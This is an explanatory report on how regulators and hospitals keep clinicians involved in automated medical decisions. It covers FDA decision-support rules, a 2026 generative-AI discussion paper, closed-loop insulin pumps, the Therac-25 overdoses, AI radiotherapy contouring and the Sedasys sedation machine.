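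Class I devices, such as bandages, must meet general requirements for manufacturing, labelling and reporting, but most need no FDA review before sale. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device, such as a particular performance test. Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. For a class III device, such as a pacemaker, the company usually needs premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, often from clinical trials.

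A new type of device has no predicate, so the law places it in class III by default, even if the risk is modest. The De Novo route lets the company ask the FDA to put the device in class I or II. The company must show that general requirements, with special controls where necessary, can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and later products can use this device as their predicate.

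When the FDA grants a De Novo request for the first product of its kind, it also sets requirements for later ones. Suppose it grants a request for software that reads a scan without a doctor, and the special controls require a study of how often the software misses disease. Competitors must then meet the same controls, but they can apply through the 510(k) process instead of making a new De Novo request. Whether a clinician must approve each output is a separate matter, as in Europe. It depends on the intended purpose that the FDA authorised, any limits in the special controls, and the law on who may practise medicine.

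### Could check, or does check

The Cures Act criterion is whether the software is intended to let a clinician review its advice, regardless of whether clinicians actually do so or find the errors when they try. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to see whether their software meets this fourth criterion, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that users must catch.

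If a doctor receives 40 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to review the evidence for each, the reviews take two hours a day, which few doctors have. A company can do what the FDA recommends by supplying the evidence, even if most users never open it.

One argument for the looser rule is that a recommendation is only one of many inputs into a clinician's decision. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, makes this argument and adds that regulation should not put needless barriers in the way of useful tools. The old rule also gave developers a poor incentive. If one antibiotic was clearly right, a company could avoid device regulation by adding inferior alternatives to make a list, which did not help the patient. Doctors make mistakes without software, so delaying a good program can also cause harm.

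These are good arguments for letting a program name the best treatment when the evidence clearly favours it. They are weaker when the program has to determine whether there is only one reasonable option. One of the FDA's examples is a program that may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the program wrongly rules out the true diagnosis, the doctor may never see it, and has no list of other diagnoses to compare.

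In 2022, the FDA warned that automation bias may be more likely if software gives one answer instead of a list. Its 2026 guidance still describes automation bias and how urgency makes it worse, but no longer contains the warning about single answers. A shorter list does not always lead to a worse decision, and a doctor may well ignore a long one, but the FDA loosened the rule without requiring companies to test what happens when the single answer is wrong.

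The exemption also provides no good way to find out later whether the software has harmed patients. Device law does not require makers of exempt software to report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, and hospitals already miss much of the harm that occurs on their wards. The Cures Act does require the FDA to report on the risks and benefits of exempt software, and the hospital association wrote its letter in response to the agency's request for input on that report. The association wants the FDA to make the single-recommendation policy permanent instead of leaving it to enforcement discretion. That change would be easier to justify if developers had first measured how often clinicians reject bad recommendations, which they could do by inserting known errors into simulated cases.

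### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

Generative AI makes the boundary harder to apply. A conventional program might compare a few test results with a guideline, but a large language model can answer almost any question and may phrase its answer differently each time. A doctor can check the sources it cites, but its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might oversee such software. On its page for the paper, the agency stresses that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas would require new legal powers. The consultation closed on 19 October.

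The paper sets out a possible grid for rating risk by how independently the software acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, independence ranges from general information, to advice that directs the user to do something, to action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin would rank high even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous systems, one that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

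Unlike the Cures Act criteria, the grid includes severity directly. It also does not depend on the developer's wording, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The FDA would consider where a conversation is likely to lead, because a chatbot may start with general facts and end by telling the user what to do. Tools for patients might rank higher because patients can't easily check the output. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency is also considering the harms of sending too few people to a doctor, which delays care, and of sending too many, which causes anxiety and wastes resources.

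The FDA is considering evaluating devices before sale with what it describes as a competency-based approach inspired by how physicians are trained and assessed. Patel and Blumenthal had proposed something similar, overseeing clinical AI much as society oversees clinicians throughout their careers, according to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*. No one can test a chatbot on every conversation it might have, or a medical student on every possible patient.

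The assessment would start with benchmarks for the finished product as well as the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten elements in the FDA's paper, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, and staying within the intended purpose when a user tries to push the software beyond it. Others cover medical knowledge, gathering the right facts from a patient, and calculating doses according to weight or kidney function. Testers would also repeat and rephrase questions to check whether the answers stayed consistent, and compare results across patient groups. For agents that carry out tasks, testers would look for human checkpoints before irreversible actions, which comes close to requiring sign-off for those actions.

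Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic settings. The least demanding method would be to run the software on past patient data. In a shadow deployment, the software would process current cases while clinicians treated the patients without seeing its output. Developers could also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge the software's answers in real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA would demand more evidence for riskier devices but would not require a prospective study for all of them.

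The comparison with doctors is limited because a language model may pass the same exams as a doctor yet fail on a case the doctor would find easy. The element on repeated and rephrased questions partly addresses this problem. The benchmarks would also test whether how the software communicates encourages automation bias. The exemption for decision support does not require anyone to test for this.

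A more contentious idea is to accept greater uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks, watch for changes in performance and have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of frequently updated software and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its point about updates is fair. Still, this monitoring is retrospective, so the first patients could be harmed before anyone finds a problem.

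### The responses

The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for their devices' safety and performance, because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate them. This position is hard to reconcile with the Cures Act exemption, because if doctors and hospitals are poorly placed to evaluate generative AI, they may also struggle to judge the basis of exempt software's advice.

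The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to handle the reporting, while device companies asked the FDA to use its existing rules instead of adding new ones.

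The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include manufacturers, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but does not want them to become a new classification system. It also objects to the word "competency" because it might suggest that software has general, humanlike ability, and it prefers tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. It warns that sharp lines on the grid would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. The Cures Act already contains such a line, since a company may avoid FDA review by adding study reports to its software.

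The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified human reviews an output before it affects care. The grid would have the same weakness as the Cures Act if it gave credit merely for having a reviewer.

Formal FDA policy could take months or years, according to Covington. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency can set precedents through individual decisions. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics describes as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol and supervised by a clinician.

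Covington points out that the discussion paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. The proposed tests would apply only to devices, so a language model that recommends a treatment to a doctor and shows its sources might never have to undergo them.

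## Insulin pumps that set doses without approval

Regulators in the United States and Europe let closed-loop pumps deliver insulin, a high-alert medication, without a clinician approving each dose. The pumps measure glucose, calculate a dose and deliver it about every five minutes, or about 288 times a day.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues, so they have to take it every day. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little insulin for several hours can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also kill. The right dose changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep. Without automation, the patient or a parent makes these adjustments, because no clinician can approve every one.

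### The loop and its limits

A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid around the cells and sends a reading every few minutes. Software on the pump or a phone, called the controller, calculates how much insulin to give, and the pump delivers it under the skin. The pump gives a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, which cover a meal or lower high glucose.

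Controllers calculate doses in several ways. One bases the dose on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Another uses a mathematical model of the body to forecast glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast. A third applies rules of thumb that engineers have taken from diabetes specialists. Systems also forecast over different periods, from 30 minutes for Control-IQ to 60 minutes for Omnipod 5 and six hours for twiist, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators. A longer forecast suits insulin, which keeps working for hours, but it leaves more time for a snack or a run to make the forecast inaccurate.

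Tandem Diabetes Care, the American company that makes Control-IQ, explains in its user guide what the software does at each predicted glucose level, measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Glucose forecast for 30 minutes ahead | What Control-IQ does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Reduces basal insulin, to zero if necessary |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces basal insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Delivers the programmed basal rate |
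| Above 160 | Increases basal insulin, up to a maximum |
| Above 180 | Can add a correction bolus, at most once an hour |

Suppose a woman's pump delivers 40 units of insulin a day. Her clinician programs a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour and a correction factor, which is the expected drop in glucose from one unit. NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) recommends a factor below 1,580 divided by the pump's daily insulin, which is 39.5 here. The clinician chooses 36.

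At 3 p.m. her sensor shows glucose at 170 mg/dL, rising by 1 mg/dL a minute, so a simple projection puts her at 200 in half an hour. (The real software also allows for insulin that is still working.) Control-IQ has already raised her basal rate, and because 200 is above 180, it also calculates a correction. Its target is 110, so it divides the 90-point difference by 36 to get 2.5 units. It delivers 60 percent of that, or 1.5 units, which leaves a margin in case the forecast is wrong.

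She then goes for a run. At four o'clock the sensor reads 130 and is falling by 1.5 a minute, which gives a forecast of 85, so the pump reduces her basal insulin. Ten minutes later the reading is 115 and falling by 1.6 a minute. The forecast is now 67, so the pump suspends basal insulin completely without anyone's approval. It resumes delivery at a reduced rate once the forecast recovers.

Suspending insulin for half an hour withholds only 0.4 units, which would eventually have lowered her glucose by about 14 mg/dL. The three o'clock correction was enough to lower it by 54 mg/dL, and the pump cannot remove the part that is still working. Tandem warns that Control-IQ does not treat low glucose, so she may have to stop and eat some sugar. Limits on how much insulin the software can add therefore matter more than its ability to suspend delivery.

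Control-IQ calculates its maximum basal rate from the correction factor, the patient's total daily insulin and the insulin still active in the body. Omnipod 5 gives no automatic boluses but can raise basal insulin to four times its usual rate, according to ADCES, while twiist can raise it to a maximum programmed into the pump. These limits protect patients better against one bad reading than against a sensor that reads too high for hours.

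The software also needs a fallback for when the sensor stops sending data. After 20 minutes without a reading, Control-IQ returns to the programmed basal rate, capped at 3 units an hour. According to the FDA file copied by Innolitics, Omnipod 5 gives no more than preprogrammed basal insulin. The iLet, which its developers call a bionic pancreas, asks the user to enter blood glucose readings and uses those for up to 72 hours, then stops delivering insulin. In each case the patient takes over, rather than a clinician as in ordinary escalation.

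### From typed commands to a class II device

*Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, describes two early randomised hospital studies, from around 2008 to 2011, in which staff completed the loop by hand, typing each sensor reading into the controller and each of its commands into the pump. The first randomised crossover study of a fully automatic loop followed in 2012. It took place in the clinic, with 38 patients at three centres and a laptop wired to the equipment. Thabit, Elleri and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, pooled studies in which 40 adults and adolescents slept at home with the loop running and no researcher watching.

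Commercial products first automated withholding insulin, which is safer than automating its delivery. Medtronic's 2013 MiniMed 530G suspended delivery when glucose fell to a set threshold. Caffrey (2016) recalls in *FDA Approves Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, 1st Hybrid Closed Loop System* that people with type 1 diabetes objected loudly when others called it an artificial pancreas.

The FDA approved the MiniMed 670G on 28 September 2016, and Medtronic (2016) announced it as the world's first approved hybrid closed loop. "Hybrid" meant the software adjusted basal insulin by itself, while the user still entered the carbohydrates in each meal and approved the bolus, according to MassDevice's *FDA approves Medtronics artificial pancreas MinMed 670G hybrid closed loop system*. The 670G went through premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. ACP's *Spotlight on new technologies for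 type 1 diabetes* (2016) reports that the approval covered patients aged 14 and over and was based on a Medtronic-funded study of 124 patients.

Three years later the FDA put a more automated system in a lower risk class. Tandem filed a De Novo request for Control-IQ in July 2019, and in December the agency created a class II device type for it, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. "Interoperable" means the software can work with separately authorised sensors and pumps. In the EU, Rule 22 of the device regulation puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest.

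FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists the special controls. A manufacturer must provide clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the controller, and a study showing that they can operate it safely. The controller may connect only to sensors and pumps that meet FDA requirements for this role, unless the agency accepts an alternative. Treatment must stay safe if the connection drops. The software must log every command, malfunction and alarm so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The manufacturer must train both users and health professionals, and the label must disclose how often severe low glucose and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study. The FDA can also require the company to collect data after sale to look for rare harms.

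Nothing in the list requires a clinician to approve a dose. The first risk in the FDA's table is harm from inappropriate drug delivery, which the agency addresses with clinical data, software testing, training and labelling.

Later controllers have used the same device type. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm under it on 3 December 2025 (FDA, 2025) and, in February 2026, MiniMed software that responds to predicted low glucose (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). The range of patients has also grown. Control-IQ+, which Tandem launched in March 2025, is for people with type 1 diabetes from the age of two and type 2 diabetes from 18 (Tandem Diabetes Care, *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology*). Tandem Diabetes Care announced that it accepts body weights from 20 to 440 pounds, whereas the earlier version started at 55. In November 2026, MiniMed (2026) announced FDA clearance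 of its first tubeless pump, which people can wear for up to seven days.

### What the trials compared

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) wrote that closed loops still needed randomised trials, although the 670G had already been on sale for some time. Their own study, the International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, tested Control-IQ. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) describes the other main trial, which tested the iLet. Both trials measured time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months.

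| | International Diabetes Closed Loop | Bionic pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 168, aged 14 to 71 | 326, aged 6 to 79 |
| Length | 26 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Comparison group | Pump and sensor without a closed loop | Usual insulin delivery and a sensor; 30% had a hybrid closed loop |
| Time in range, automated group | 61% to 71% | 51% to 65% |
| Time in range, comparison group | 59% to 59% | 51% to 54% |
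| HbA1c, automated group | 7.40% to 7.06% | 7.9% to 7.3% |
| HbA1c, comparison group | 7.40% to 7.39% | 7.7% to 7.7% |
| Severe low-glucose events | None in either group | 10 among 219 people, against 3 among 107 |

After adjustment, each system added 11 percentage points of time in range, or 2.6 hours a day. Control-IQ's advantage was greatest just before dawn. At 5 a.m., the median patient in the closed-loop group was in range 89 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent in the comparison group. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell by 13 minutes a day, so the improvement did not come with more low blood sugar.

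The safety result for the iLet is less certain. Episodes of severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 without it. With only 13 events, the difference could easily be chance, and the true rate with the iLet could be anywhere from about half the comparison group's rate to several times as high. Russell and colleagues point out that both rates were below the 24.1 recorded in a US diabetes registry, but people who join trials may be more careful than the average patient. Two of the trial's designers were employees and shareholders of the manufacturer, Beta Bionics, which provided the devices and part of the funding.

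Larger samples support the main finding for Control-IQ. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found that time in range rose by about 12 percentage points, though daytime lows did not fall significantly. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Breton and Kovatchev (2021) followed 9,451 users, and the median user kept the automation running 94 percent of the time. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* found fewer severe lows and less ketoacidosis over a year than expected from historical rates. That comparison is weaker evidence than a trial because diabetes care had also improved in other ways.

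These studies mostly compared closed-loop software with patients managing their own insulin. None compared it with a clinician approving each dose, a service nobody offers outside hospitals.

### When the loop fails

In March 2019, during the Control-IQ trial, the researchers found a software error that in some cases stopped insulin for up to several hours or delivered a wrong bolus when the insulin restarted. They suspended automatic dosing as a precaution, and 33 patients ran their pumps manually for up to four weeks until an update arrived over the internet. No one was seriously harmed.

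Infusion tubing caused more problems than the dosing software. If the tube under the skin blocks or comes loose, the controller goes on counting insulin that the patient never receives. A failure of this kind caused the only case of ketoacidosis in the Control-IQ trial. The iLet trial required reports of these failures only for people using the device, which makes its counts of high-glucose episodes misleading. The automated group had 214 reported episodes, nearly all from such failures, and the comparison group had two, but the automated group spent less time with high glucose overall.

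Faulty apps and sensors have caused injuries after sale. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA listed 224 injuries and no deaths. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors read too low, and reported 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. Those figures include people who inject their own insulin. But the warning also covered Libre 3 Plus sensors, which several closed-loop systems accept, and a falsely low reading makes these systems withhold insulin that the patient needs.

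Hydroxyurea, a treatment for sickle cell disease and some cancers, makes the sensors used with Control-IQ read too high, so the pump may deliver too much insulin and fail to sound its low-glucose alarm. Tandem tells patients on hydroxyurea not to use the system. The controller cannot detect that someone has started taking the drug, so this protection depends on the prescriber and the patient.

### Approving the rules instead of the dose

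Clinicians now approve the rules these insulin pumps use to set doses, rather than each dose. The FDA reviews the algorithm and its limits. A clinician decides whether the system suits a particular patient, prescribes it and usually chooses the settings. The patient reports meals, responds to alarms and replaces parts that fail. Hospitals' standing orders work similarly, but a nurse normally reads the order before acting on it.

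When a clinician approves a rule instead of each dose, a single mistake can affect many doses. If the clinician in the earlier example had entered a correction factor of 18 instead of 36, the three o'clock correction would have been 3 units instead of 1.5, and every later correction would also have been too large until someone noticed. The controller runs about 26,000 cycles in the three months between typical clinic visits. At each visit, the clinician looks at summaries of the results (retrospective review) and adjusts the settings if there were too many highs or lows.

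How much the clinician approves depends on the system. ADCES lists basal rates and the correction factor as the settings that affect Control-IQ's automatic dosing. On the MiniMed 780G, automatic dosing depends on a glucose target and on how long the system assumes insulin stays active. The iLet needs only the patient's body weight and a choice among three glucose targets. It calculates all the doses itself and adapts them over time, and neither the patient nor the clinician can change any of them, so the clinician approves little more than the prescription.

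Removing the settings also removes the chance of entering them wrongly, and the iLet trial suggests that patients do well without them. But a fixed algorithm cannot adjust for a patient whose insulin needs fall outside its range. Two children in the trial had long periods of high glucose while the device was giving the maximum its algorithm allowed, and they were prescribed additional long-acting insulin.

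Reporting meals is the patient's main remaining task. With most systems, patients enter the grams of carbohydrate, while iLet users enter only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. These reports affect the dose, and some patients get around the software by reporting food they haven't eaten, which ADCES warns can cause low glucose. Newer algorithms may make reporting optional. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a first trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm in 24 adults, which suggests that the algorithm may keep glucose on target without meal announcements. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare episodes of severe low glucose.

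Software has also started to help with the settings. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* describes a separate FDA class II device type for programs that use sensor data to recommend changes to a patient's insulin treatment, including tools that advise health professionals on pump settings. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* reports that DreaMed gained clearance in September 2026 for a prescription app that automatically optimises insulin dosing for adults with type 2 diabetes. If a clinician accepts a program's recommended settings without much thought, software has in effect chosen the settings as well as the doses based on them.

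### Why a hospital nurse still confirms the dose

In intensive care, a nurse typically measures a patient's blood glucose about once an hour, and a program such as Glucommander recommends a new rate for the insulin drip. The nurse confirms the rate and sets the pump. At home, a pump delivers the same drug to a sleeping child without anyone confirming the dose.

Part of the difference is due to risk. Insulin given into a vein acts faster than insulin under the skin. A sedated patient can't feel the sweating and shaking that warn of low glucose, and the patient's needs can change abruptly when staff start a steroid or stop a feed. Tandem warns that it has not evaluated Control-IQ in critically ill patients and that the sensors may be inaccurate in them. Because a closed loop depends on accurate measurements, this is a strong reason to keep a nurse involved. The nurse's main contribution, though,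 is probably taking a reliable blood sample and knowing that the feed has stopped.

The setting also affects how practical it is to wait for approval. A nurse is already at the bedside and can confirm 24 rates a day, though this takes time. At home, requiring approval would mean finding a clinician 288 times a day or leaving the insulin unadjusted.

The case for confirming every dose looks weaker on ordinary wards. In a trial published in 2018, Bally, Thabit and colleagues tested a fully automatic closed loop in 136 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes who were not critically ill. Glucose was in the target range 66 percent of the time with the loop and 42 percent with conventional insulin treatment, and neither group had a severe low. The trial was too small to rule out rare injuries, but these patients were on the same high-alert drug and did better without a nurse confirming each dose.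 For patients like them, hospitals seem to require confirmation more because of habit and the equipment they already own than because of the danger of insulin.

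## Hospital doses that a clinician must approve or can stop

Hospitals keep a clinician involved in many doses that a machine could calculate or deliver by itself. Sometimes a doctor must sign before treatment starts, as in radiotherapy, and sometimes a nurse or operator watches and can stop the machine. This protects the patient only if that person can tell when the dose is wrong, and the operators of one radiotherapy machine in the 1980s could not.

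### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25 and had installed 11 of the machines in the United States and Canada.

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter absorbed much of the output. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received nearly all of it.

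On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. On the Therac-25, AECL left most of this protection to software, some of it reused from earlier machines. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

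On 21 March 1986, a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation). The operator, who was experienced, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then quickly moved the cursor back, changed it to "e" for electrons, and pressed the return key through the remaining fields.

The operator changed the "x" to an "e" too quickly for the software. One routine had already read the "x" and was setting the magnets for an X-ray beam, which took about eight seconds, and it did not detect her correction. Another part of the program read the "e" and moved the turntable to the electron position. The program did not check that the two settings agreed. The screen showed the treatment as verified, and she turned on the beam.

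The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and displayed a dose far below the one the operator had requested. It often stopped for trivial reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did, and the machine fired again. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

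Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. A physician saw the reddened skin, suspected an electric shock and sent him home. The centre treated other patients on the machine for the rest of the day. The man died of complications five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine but could not reproduce the fault, and the centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a patient with skin cancer on his face. The patient died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reconstruct what she had typed, and had to practise until he could type fast enough to trigger the malfunction himself.

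The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software used a counter to record whether the turntable still needed checking, and zero meant it was safe to proceed. The counter went up each time a set-up routine ran, but it could hold only 256 values, so it regularly returned to zero. If the operator pressed the set button at that moment, the software skipped the check. The University of Washington's *Software Can Kill* reports that the intended total dose was 86 rads and that the patient died in April 1987.

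The Therac-20 contained the same data-entry fault that caused the Tyler overdoses, but it never hurt anyone. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students used the machine. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, which triggered the fault, and the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner report that AECL eventually added a similar safeguard to the Therac-25, a circuit that shuts off the beam after one dangerous pulse regardless of what the software does.

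A doctor had prescribed a normal dose for the Tyler patients, and an operator at the controls had the power to stop the treatment. Neither could prevent the overdoses, because the operator's information about the dose came from the machine. It displayed an underdose because the strong beam had overwhelmed its radiation detectors. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that it is unrealistic to rely on operators to catch errors, especially if the design gives them no way to detect one. Unlike the fuses in Chicago, the operator's check was not independent by ISMP's standard for double checks.

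### Who signs a radiotherapy plan today

In modern radiotherapy, a radiation oncologist approves the treatment plan before the first session. Staff first outline the tumour and nearby organs on the patient's CT scan, which is called contouring. Planning software then looks for beam angles and intensities that give the tumour its full dose while keeping the dose to each organ below a limit. A specialist planner refines the result, and the oncologist reviews and signs it. A medical physicist checks the plan and the data that will go to the machine. At each session, radiographers confirm the patient's identity and position before they start the beam.

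A clinician signs a radiation treatment plan once for many sessions, so an error in the plan can repeat every day for weeks. The first Tyler patient was due to receive 6,000 rads in about 33 sessions of 180 rads each, and courses of that length are still common.

AI now drafts both the contours and the plans. It outlines organs well, since their shapes are fairly predictable, and this saves a tedious job. The tumour is harder to outline because the oncologist must also decide how far cancer may have spread beyond what the scan shows.

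A wrong contour is difficult to catch later because the software calculates each organ's dose from its contour. If the AI draws the spinal cord half a centimetre from its true position, the planning software protects the wrong strip of tissue and reports that the cord is within its limit. An oncologist who reads only the dose figures will miss the error, which is visible only when someone compares the contour with the scan.

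Professional guidance therefore requires human review of the contours themselves. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, allowed hospitals to use nine AI contouring products while they gathered more evidence, provided a health professional reviewed the contours and edited them where necessary. A 2024 guideline from ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, and AAPM, the American medical physics society, focuses on how developers and hospitals should validate such models before relying on them.

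How carefully people review may depend on what is at stake. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer*, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) asked reviewers to choose between a treatment plan made by software and one made by a person, without telling them which was which. Reviewers preferred the software's plan in 83 percent of cases in a simulation, but in only 61 percent when their choice determined a real patient's treatment, although they found about as many of the software's plans acceptable in both settings. This is encouraging about doctors who know that a patient depends on their answer, but it also means that a hospital should be wary of approval rates from a test in which nobody would be treated.

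Clinicians have less time to review plans on newer machines. In online adaptive radiotherapy, software redraws the contours and recalculates the plan at each session to allow for a fuller bladder or a shrinking tumour. A clinician approves the new plan while the patient lies on the table. A longer review gives the organs more time to move, which makes the new plan less accurate.

### Sedasys and the anaesthetist down the hall

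The patient's body gives much faster feedback during sedation. Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave the fast-acting sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested alertness by asking the patient, through an earpiece and a vibrating handset, to squeeze a switch, and it limited dose increases if the patient did not respond.

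The machine could reduce a dose without a clinician but needed a person to raise one. If blood oxygen fell to 92 percent, it sounded an alarm and suspended the drug, then resumed at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If a more serious alarm sounded for low oxygen or stopped breathing, it shut off the drug until a clinician restarted it.

The clinician could also press a button for an extra dose, and did so in 77 percent of the colonoscopies in the main trial. For a patient weighing 80 kilograms, the extra dose was 20 milligrams over about 16 seconds. The drip took more than three minutes to give that much at its highest permitted starting rate. The only absolute limit was a 90-second wait between extra doses. If the patient had stopped breathing, the machine warned the clinician but still let them give the dose.

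That trial randomised 1,000 patients at eight sites in 2007. Half had Sedasys and half had the usual sedation, midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The main measure was a score that combined how far, how long and how often a patient's oxygen fell too low.

| | Colonoscopy: Sedasys | Colonoscopy: usual sedation | Upper endoscopy: Sedasys | Upper endoscopy: usual sedation |
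|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients whose oxygen fell too low | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92 | 76 | 92 | 77 |

The difference in the low-oxygen score was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. No patient in the Sedasys group had a serious adverse event, but 12 (2.4 percent) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 (1.0 percent) in the other group. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance, but it was the result that troubled the FDA.

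The trial also changed both the drug and the method of delivery, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the machine. It didn't compare Sedasys with propofol given by an anaesthetist, whom the machine might have replaced.

An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to recommend approving the machine with conditions, but the agency refused in February 2010 because the data did not give reasonable assurance of safety (FDA, 2011). Propofol's label restricted it to people trained in general anaesthesia, and the FDA thought the cases of deep sedation were a reason not to let others give it. The agency also considered the company's proposed training inadequate, partly because no study had tested whether it improved outcomes. Europe and Canada approved the machine in May 2010.

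Ethicon appealed. It reached an agreement with the FDA and then received a letter saying that the machine was approvable, as FDAnews' *J&J's Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012) reports. Full approval followed on 3 May 2013. The main trial was still the one from 2007. What had changed was the people around the machine:

- One trained member of the team had to monitor the patient and the sedation, and could not take part in the procedure.
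- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available for emergencies.
- The patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild illness.

The FDA also required the company to measure whether the human safeguard worked, which regulators rarely demand of decision support. One study would record how trained users responded to alarms in 866 patients, and the FDA expected a response every time. A single confirmed failure to respond would keep the requirement for an anaesthesia professional in place. A second study, of 7,430 patients, would count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient. The FDA would accept at most one rescue, and none that resulted from poor training.

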